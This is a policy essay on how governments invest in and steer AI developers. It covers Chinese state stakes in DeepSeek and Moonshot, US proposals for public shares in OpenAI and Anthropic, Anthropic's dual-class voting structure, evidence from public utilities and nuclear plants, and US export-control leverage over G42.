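Chinese state bodies have become large investors in AI. Investors linked to the government took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the financial data company PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Much of the money comes from funds that central and local governments set up to buy minority stakes. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the "Big Fund", which finances Chinese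 chipmakers.

DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84 percent of it directly and indirectly. In May the press wrongly reported that the Big Fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round, as in TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. The round closed in June at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) puts Tencent's contribution at 10 billion yuan and the national AI fund's at 1 billion, about 2 percent of the total.

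The national AI fund reportedly received voting shares in DeepSeek itself, while Tencent and the other outside investors got no voting rights. The Information first reported the "unusual deal structure", citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal.

Company registration records support part of this account. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) shows that the national AI fund is a direct shareholder in DeepSeek, with about 0.28 percent. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other investors hold about 8.52 percent through a partnership. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the partnership, according to Liu's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (2026). Investors in such a partnership normally leave the voting to its manager, so Liang presumably casts the votes on Tencent's shares.

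The records do not show whether the state fund has any special rights. DeepSeek never announced the funding round, and AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) notes that the stock-exchange filings of two small investors do not make clear what rights their shares carry. A private agreement could give the fund a veto or access to DeepSeek's plans, but nobody has published one. Without such an agreement, the fund cannot outvote the founder, because it has 0.28 percent of the votes and the founder has most of them.

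State investors took a larger part in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined it in October. Liu cites reports that the round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, 27 percent of it state capital, though DeepSeek has confirmed neither figure. The state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom joined a second partnership, which owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of this partnership's money, so it indirectly owns about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. If 27 percent of the partnership's money is state capital, state investors own about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek through it. Liang controls the manager of this partnership too.

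Liang could insist on these terms because investors badly wanted to invest. According to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, DeepSeek suspended the second funding round in July, partly because Liang was annoyed by viral posts about what he had told earlier investors. In the posts, which Bloomberg could not verify, he reportedly discussed China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States. The investors came back, and the round raised about twice its original target.

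Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, sees a different purpose in the national AI fund's investment. She argues in The Wire China that it lets the state align DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese AI industry. If DeepSeek designs its models to run well on Chinese chips, more developers around the world have a reason to buy those chips. This is a plausible account of what officials want, but DeepSeek released its V4 model, reportedly adapted for Huawei's chips, in April, two months before the fund's investment closed. American export controls had already given the company a strong reason to adapt its models to Chinese chips.

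### Moonshot's shareholders

State bodies own more of Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, but their holdings are harder to see because none of these bodies appears on the register of direct shareholders. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund holds the most, 7.4 percent, and a district asset office holds 0.1 percent.

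State investors own their shares through layers of funds. According to Sina's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026), a Shenzhen investment fund holds 11.76 percent of Moonshot, and the national pension fund provided 29.37 percent of that fund's money. Multiplying the two gives the pension fund an indirect stake of about 3.5 percent in Moonshot. A company owned by the city of Shenzhen provided another 22.03 percent of the fund's money. Cheng's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026) reports that more state investors arrived in May, including a Beijing fund for AI companies and one linked to the Shanghai Guosheng Group.

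Adding up these holdings overstates how much control they give. The manager of an investment fund usually votes its shares, and a pension fund mostly wants a good return. Eighteen bodies from different cities and levels of government would also have to agree on what they wanted from Moonshot before they could act as one shareholder.

### Private instructions

Officials can give Moonshot instructions without owning any of these shares. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 China's economic planning agency quietly told Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Meta's purchase of Manus had reportedly prompted the instruction, and the agency ordered Meta and Manus to reverse the deal that same month.

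Moonshot also had to change its legal structure. Like many Chinese start-ups, it had an overseas holding company, which makes foreign investment easier. In May it told shareholders that it would dismantle this structure to meet tighter government requirements for listing abroad, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). It has since applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Regulators had much the same power over Moonshot as they once had over Ant, because a company needs their consent to list.

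Chinese officials have used private advice, often called "window guidance", to keep companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia made for China, especially for government work. The next month the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold very few H20s that autumn, which suggests that its customers followed the guidance, though Nvidia also blamed growing competition in China. The guidance probably delayed AI developers, since many of them preferred Nvidia's chips and accompanying software.

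Chinese officials also gave private advice before the travel limits of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they were advising leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States.

Officials can give private instructions quickly, withdraw them easily, and adjust them to one company's circumstances. But a company that receives its instructions by phone has no written order to show a court, and other companies may have to guess whether the same instructions apply to them. Outsiders usually learn of these instructions from leaks, so they hear about only some of them.

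### Do shareholdings explain state control?

Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Large companies of both kinds receive subsidies, depend on officials for access to markets and carry out government policies. The founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private companies were current or former members of political bodies such as legislatures and advisory councils.

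Ant's case and the planning agency's instruction to Moonshot both fit the argument well. But political connections can also give companies influence over officials. Milhaupt and Zheng think this happens often, and attribute much of Chinese state capitalism to companies' success in capturing the state. A founder who sits in a legislature may be there to receive instructions, to seek favours, or both.

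If the government can direct companies without owning them, its investments may matter more for whom they attract than for the control they provide. Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu tested this in *Investing with the Government* (2024), a field experiment with managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity funds. The managers rated invented profiles of possible investors in their funds. The researchers randomly varied the investors' characteristics, including whether they had government ties. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to match the managers with real investors who suited their answers.

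In the experiment, managers of private funds on average preferred investors without government ties. The best-performing managers disliked government investors most, while managers of government-owned funds did not mind them. Answers to further questions suggested that the main reason was fear of political interference in decisions. A state that invests widely may therefore end up with weaker partners, because strong ones can find money elsewhere. The result may not apply exactly to AI developers, since these managers choose companies to invest in rather than run them. But DeepSeek's second funding round fits it fairly well, since Liang took the state's money and kept the voting rights.

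*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compares the AI investments of Chinese government venture funds with those of private ones. It found that the government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, but that those companies improved after the investment. Private funds then tended to follow with their own investments, particularly when a local government had backed a weak-looking company in its own area.

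This result is more hopeful than the falling productivity that Branstetter, Li and Ren found among subsidised Chinese companies. Local officials may know about promising companies that investors in Beijing or Shanghai overlook. But private investors may follow because they expect a company with a government shareholder to get contracts and permits. If so, the later growth is weak evidence of officials' skill at choosing companies. The study also measures companies' performance, not how far state investors influenced their decisions.

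### Content, secrets and safety

China has used its power over companies to control what AI products tell their users. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a government security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with politically sensitive questions. Under a technical standard from that year, developers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model is meant to refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95 percent of them. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, but political content comes first on its list of risks.

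The government has also tried hard to keep AI companies Chinese. It reversed the sale of Manus, restricted researchers' travel and required approval for American investment. But it lets developers give away their models. According to Fan and Li, Liang has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep developing open-source models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also open-source. Officials therefore seem to care more about keeping the people and companies that can build new models than about keeping existing models secret.

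No public evidence shows Chinese officials using a shareholding or a private instruction to hold back a model because of the harm it could do. Kimi K3 would have been an obvious candidate, because British and American testers found that it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network, and 18 government bodies indirectly owned part of its developer, Moonshot. Instructions often stay secret, so officials may have asked Moonshot for safeguards that outsiders don't know about. A voluntary safety framework that China's government published in 2024 does discuss the use of AI to make weapons and the possibility of people losing control of AI.

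If Chinese officials wanted to delay a dangerous model, they could probably do so faster than American officials could. The CAC already tests chatbots before launch, and Moonshot would be unlikely to defy a regulator while waiting for permission to list. But a delay would slow the spread of Chinese models abroad, and with it the demand for Chinese chips that Zhang thinks the state is trying to create.

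## What would a public stake in the leading AI developers change?

OpenAI has reportedly offered to give the US government up to 5 percent of its shares, worth about $43 billion. That stake would give officials almost no say over its models. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of every large AI company and to vote its shares. The security expert Bruce Schneier proposes that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic entirely if investors lose faith in them. By early December 2026, the government had adopted none of these proposals.

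### The proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government shareholding to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. By June officials and AI executives were discussing voluntary transfers of shares. The returns might pay for a dividend to every household.

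On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan may need an act of Congress. Altman wanted the other leading developers to give the same share, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) puts the offer at between 1 and 5 percent, with no public money involved. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced an agreement since.

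Trump said in June that he had "spoken to all of them" about a partnership with the public. But a month later PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. Both could be true if Trump had raised something less specific than a stake.

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would impose a 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. The company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class, regardless of its charter. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. The company would owe the Treasury more shares each time it issued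 any to staff or investors, which would keep the public's stake at half, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax.

The president would choose a seven-member commission from lists supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

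The bill has one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. It was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders can reintroduce the bill once the Democrats take over, but Trump, who has only talked about voluntary stakes, could veto it.

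In August, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because a model loses its value within months and Chinese and open-source rivals give away models that are nearly as good. Under their proposal, if the companies collapsed, the government would turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their computing like a public water or electricity utility.

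Waiting for a collapse would also reduce the compensation the government would owe the owners. No collapse has happened so far. Anthropic has filed to list on the stock market, and OpenAI reportedly hopes for a valuation of $1 trillion when it lists. Even after a collapse, it might be hard to keep the staff, because Google and Meta would probably still be hiring. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want civil-service pay and accept that some researchers would leave.

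### Who wants a public stake, and why

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the profits. This is a weak argument for a public stake in particular. A novelist whose books helped train a model would receive the same payment as someone who has never written anything, so the argument supports royalties for authors at least as well.

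Patterson and Mallaby make a better argument for a public stake. If AI replaces a lot of human labour, income will move from workers to whoever owns the machines, and the poorer half of Americans own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth. Shares in AI companies would be a kind of insurance for them, because the shares would be worth most if their wages fell most.

OpenAI may have less generous motives. Mallaby thinks the company is short of money and wants to show investors that the government is on its side. After the US government took its stake in Intel, the commerce secretary asked other technology companies to consider buying Intel's chips, and Altman may hope for similar help. But Altman raised the idea with Trump more than a year before the planned listing, so it probably isn't only a way to sell shares.

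Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Microsoft and Meta have more to lose. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so issuing new shares to the government would dilute its holding. Sanders's bill would go much further by requiring companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them within 90 days, so Meta could no longer own both Instagram and the laboratory that trains its models.

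David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier this year, fears that officials could use a state-owned AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and enforce a single ideology. The danger depends on the terms of the stake. For example, a 1 percent holding gave the Chinese state a say in choosing ByteDance's chief censor.

Market-liberal writers object to public ownership more generally. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes the bill as a new regulatory regime for the industry. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. AI companies belong to their investors, and a court might have to decide whether taking half of one is a tax or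 a seizure that requires compensation.

Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. To prevent this, Sanders would treat a foreign company that takes over an American developer as American for tax purposes if largely the same people still own or manage it. This would not stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

### What the shares would decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 listing documents can be used to test how much control a stake would give. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of share, which are listed below.

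| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9 percent of most votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of most votes | None |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

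The trust exists to keep the company to its public mission, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. The founders' share carries the right to fill the remaining board seats. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 10 percent of the company. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the votes.

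The Class A shares carry 49.9 percent of the vote, so if the government held 5 percent of them, it would have about 2.5 percent of the vote. With half of them, it would have about 25 percent. Even if it owned all of them, the founders could outvote it by 50.1 to 49.9. It could not elect a director in any of these cases. According to the filing, buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

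A large government holding would matter in a few situations. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so a government with half of Class A would have half of the total vote and need very little other support to win. The founders' share disappears if the number of them still at the company stays below three for 90 days, though the trust would still choose most of the board. Under Delaware law, a government with half of Class A could also block charter changes that would harm that class in particular.

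None of this would let the government take a model off the market, as its export letter did in June.

Sanders's bill would get round the founders because it takes half of every class. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. If the two F shares divided that class's votes equally, the public fund would have 25.05 percent from Class F and 24.95 percent from Class A, exactly half of the total. It could block a merger but could not pass anything against everyone else. The fund and the trust would also each hold one vote on the majority of the board. If they disagreed, the existing directors would normally stay until somebody broke the tie, possibly a court. (A company that underpaid the tax would face a penalty based on 60 percent instead of 50, which might settle the matter.)

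Like Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI separate voting power from ownership. Elon Musk owns about 42 percent of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, but has more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). His shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, so a 5 percent stake in public shares would bring about 1 percent of the votes. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors. A government that wanted influence over any of these companies would need special rights, such as the veto the U.S. government obtained at U.S. Steel. Deutscher found no sign of whether officials would ask AI developers for a veto.

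### What the shares would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and by July Anthropic was worth $965 billion. The United States has roughly 134 million households, so 5 percent of each company comes to little per household:

| Holding | Value | Per household | Per household each year, if the fund paid out 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $318 | $16 |
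| 5 percent of Anthropic | $48.25 billion | $360 | $18 |
| Both | $90.85 billion | $678 | $34 |

The shares could rise to several times their current value or lose much of it. A five percent stake in Google or Meta would add more than either of these two.

Sanders's fund would be far larger, at $7 trillion. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that a 5 percent payout would give every American more than $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would supply only about $900 billion of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from companies such as chipmakers and data-centre owners, so the bill would tax companies like Nvidia at least as much as AI laboratories.

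It is also unclear where the cash would come from. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell shares. Many AI companies pay no dividends. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Unless the profitable companies paid very large dividends, Congress would have to find much of the money elsewhere or let the fund sell shares.

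### The owner as regulator

Suppose the government owns 5 percent of a developer worth $965 billion. Government testers find that a new model is dangerously good at hacking and recommend holding it back for two months. Investors expect the company to lose customers, and its shares fall by 4 percent. The government loses about $1.9 billion on paper, and would lose about $19 billion if it owned half the company.

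The testers would lose nothing themselves, but the officials they advise might be proud of the investment. The Commerce Department already tests models and can send export letters. If it also held the AI shares, one secretary would be responsible for both the investment and the decision that could reduce its value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that a stake would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow, which suits Trump's existing preference for light regulation.

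Governments already have an interest in company profits because they tax them. The US government takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. The 5 percent stake OpenAI has offered would add a claim on about 4 cents of what remains, and Sanders's 50 percent stake would add about 40 cents. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would make the conflict only slightly worse, while Sanders's proposal would nearly triple the government's interest in profits.

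But the tax applies equally to rival developers. If officials delay OpenAI's model and customers switch to Anthropic, the treasury may collect much the same tax, but a government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money. It would also gain from an order against Anthropic, so nobody could be sure that such an order was really about safety. DeHaven makes the general point about companies that a government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", and cannot stay neutral if it also owns some of them.

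Last summer, news of OpenAI's offer appeared on 2 July, a week before the company released GPT-5.6 to the public. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and Altman had suggested a stake long before, but a rival kept waiting longer would have had reason to suspect a connection.

### Would a fund without votes solve the problem?

One reply is to hold the shares, without voting rights, in a separate fund and keep the fund's managers away from the officials who test models. If the fund held the same percentage of every leading developer, the government would also have less reason to favour one of them. Anthropic has already put non-voting shares amounting to about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, so the share structure would be easy to copy.

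Denying the managers of a public stake the right to vote or appoint directors would largely answer Sacks's objection, because they would have no formal way to tell a developer what its model should say. The government would give up little by accepting these terms at Anthropic.

Separation addresses the conflict of interest less well. The fund still gains when developers sell more, so a government that wants the fund to grow has a reason to avoid strict rules for the whole industry. It also depends on the managers' independence. Sanders would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

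Sanders keeps voting rights on the public's shares because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But his bill also forbids the commission from using those votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. Release dates are an important part of that competition, so the commission might be unable to make all the developers delay together. It could press each developer separately to delay, but each would answer that its rivals were about to launch.

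Voters might resist losing income from a public stake more than anyone else. Few would oppose a safety delay to protect $34 a year per household, but they might well oppose one to protect $1,000 a year per person. A politician who proposed a long pause would then have to explain the smaller payment.

Norway avoids much of this conflict by investing its oil fund only abroad, mostly in companies that Norwegian ministers do not regulate. The United States could not do the same with a fund meant to share the profits of its own AI developers.

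## Are state-backed AI developers easier to govern than private ones?

A government that funds an AI developer usually learns more about it than an outside regulator would, and may be able to replace its managers. But it wants the developer to succeed, so it may be slow to use its power for safety. Little of the evidence comes from AI. American regulators seem to be somewhat easier on publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities than on private ones. The history of G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, suggests that a developer's dependence on its suppliers can matter more than who owns it.

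### Why state backing might help

A ministry that lends chips to a developer can see how many are running and for how long, so it can tell when a large training run is happening. South Korea's ministry went further and had experts check the training logs of the teams it backed. A private developer's regulator normally sees only what the company must disclose by law or chooses to share. But the officials who learn most about a state-backed developer are often not the ones responsible for safety. An industry ministry may hear about a failed test months before the safety agency does, and may have no duty to tell the agency.

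A state with enough votes can also dismiss a chief executive who ignores safety advice. Outside shareholders cannot do that at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes. But state money does not always bring this power. DeepSeek's founder took state capital and kept the voting rights, and Canada is buying only about 4 percent of Cohere. Dismissal is a clumsy way to settle a dispute about one model, because the new chief executive would depend on the same researchers.

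Finally, a state can afford to lose a few months of sales, so it may accept a delay that private investors would resist. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. No contract can describe every aspect of quality, and a private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs in ways the contract does not forbid. A public manager keeps little of the saving and so has less reason to cut costs this way or to look for improvements. Public ownership therefore works best when hidden cost-cutting would do a lot of harm and innovation matters little. One of the paper's main examples is prisons, where a private operator can save money by hiring cheaper, less trained guards, at the risk of more violence.

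AI fits only half of this description. Careful safety testing is hard to specify in a contract, and a developer can save weeks by doing it badly. But innovation matters a great deal in AI, including in safety methods. The argument also assumes that the government cares about careful testing, and a ministry that wants a successful model quickly may not.

### Why it might not

Governments rarely back an AI developer mainly to make it safer. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect states to want their own AI for economic advantage and national power, and warn that an arms race may follow if states start to judge their progress against an adversary's. A two-month delay would set back a government in such a race even if it didn't care about the lost sales.

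Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994) treats the relationship between a government and a company as a bargain. Politicians want things that win them support, such as unneeded jobs at a factory, and managers want money, so politicians arrange a subsidy and managers keep the extra workers. An AI developer could offer a minister a data centre in a poor region, or a national chatbot before an election, and ask for help with a troublesome regulator in return. Private developers can make the same offer, but the managers of a state-backed developer already deal with the minister regularly.

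Kornai's soft budget constraint also weakens fines. Suppose skipping a safety test would save a developer $70 million by avoiding a delay, and the regulator is certain to find out and fine it $100 million. A private developer would lose $30 million by skipping the test. If a state sponsor quietly covers half of the fine, the developer gains $20 million.

Private developers may also expect the government to rescue them. Angela Huyue Zhang, writing in The Wire China, warns that a public stake could make an AI company "too big to fail". But she recalls that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in 2025 that a federal "backstop" could help finance its computing infrastructure. The government owned no shares in OpenAI at the time.

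### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. They studied about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and almost 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Their statistical models allowed for differences in size, local poverty and unemployment, state, year and past violations. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) summarises the results:

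| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals breaking air pollution rules | 9 percent more likely |
| Plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20 percent more likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14 percent more |
| Water utilities' monitoring violations | 29 percent more |
| Violating plants and hospitals receiving any sanction | 1 percent less likely |
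| Violating plants and hospitals receiving a fine | 20 percent less likely |
| Violating water utilities facing formal action | 3 percent less likely |

Some of these gaps are small or statistically uncertain. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, so a 9 percent increase means roughly one more facility in every hundred breaking them. Of the three gaps in punishment, only the one in fines is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution comparison to include other kinds of facility, the gap in violations was no longer significant.

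The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which may be the most relevant to AI. A water utility commits one when it fails to take samples often enough, analyse them properly or report problems promptly. This is much like an AI developer skipping a safety test or withholding the result.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the violations partly to funding. A private plant can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public one needs political support to raise its prices. This explanation doesn't apply well to AI developers, because a state that has already spent billions on chips can afford to pay for testing.

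The study's explanation for the lighter punishment applies better to AI developers. A fine on a public body falls on the same taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can realistically close a town's only water supply. A country with one serious AI developer might be just as reluctant to shut it down. But local bodies ran about 95 percent of the public water utilities in the study, and a town has much less influence over a national regulator than a national champion would.

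The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, is probably a closer comparison. It resisted environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then got Congress to exempt the dam. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977, partly from such cases, that large-scale public enterprise and widespread regulation "may be incompatible". Konisky is less pessimistic and suggests giving public bodies stronger incentives and more help to comply. He warns against treating his results as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability.

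### Nuclear plants after their sale

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those the utilities kept. For example, if fires fell by three a year at the sold reactors and by one at the others, this method would attribute a fall of two a year to the sales.

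Hausman looked at unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the reactors were sold, even though they were also generating more electricity. She thinks this was because the new owners lost large profits whenever a reactor shut down. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, so they may have lost less from an outage.

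The improvement may have been smaller than she found. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies. The effect on emergency shutdowns shrank substantially and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Still, neither analysis supports the fear that reactors would become less safe.

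This is only indirect evidence about state ownership, because most of the utilities that sold reactors were also private companies. Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that "public utility" refers to the service a company provides, whoever owns it. The main change was in how the owners earned money.

The study suggests that the profit motive can support safety when a strict regulator can close an unsafe reactor, because the owner then loses money. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant that is about to close anyway, and she could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. An AI developer also loses sales if officials withdraw its model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. But a model that helps a criminal does not break down like a faulty reactor, so it can keep earning money until somebody notices the harm.

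### G42

G42 runs data centres and develops AI models, including Jais, an Arabic language model. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. The Emirati state fund Mubadala is a shareholder. Yet the US government has had a great deal of influence over G42, because the company needs Nvidia's chips.

In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE. American officials worried that technology sold to G42 could reach China, because the company used Chinese hardware and had Chinese partners. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites reports that G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China, and later agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from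 its AI infrastructure.

That agreement was part of an April 2024 deal with Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in close consultation with both governments. Smith told Reuters the next month that Microsoft could enforce it through arbitration in London, so the United States would not have to rely on Emirati courts. According to Lim (2024), the White House liked the investment because it pushed Huawei out.

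The break with China did not extend to software. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone can download without a US licence.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy more chips, equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, if it met strict security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The department said it would monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

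In July 2026 the department went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply again to keep this access, unless they have "become U.S. companies", a condition the rule does not explain. It also gives eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, licence-free access for their Emirati operations with no expiry date. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). The United States may be using export controls to change who owns a foreign developer.

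This record shows that a foreign government can steer a state-backed developer quite far. State backing may have helped, because one powerful chairman could make the decision and a rich state could afford to replace equipment. But a private company that depended on Nvidia would have had the same reason to give in.

American officials used their influence mostly to keep technology away from China. In its announcement, Microsoft promises "responsible" AI but does not specify which dangerous abilities G42 must test for or when it should withhold a model. A foreign government that wants such promises could use the same method, but only if it controls something the developer needs as much as it needs chips.

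The licence-free period also weakens American control while it lasts. Licences for G42 had caused arguments inside the US government. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a former Commerce official as saying there would no longer be room for that debate. The Commerce Department justified the rule partly by pointing to the UAE's help against Iran. A government that needs an ally's military support may hesitate to cut off that ally's chip supply over a poorly tested model.

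Money may also give Abu Dhabi influence in Washington. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The same rule promises favourable treatment of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). This does not prove that the payments influenced the rule, but it makes the department's judgement harder to trust.

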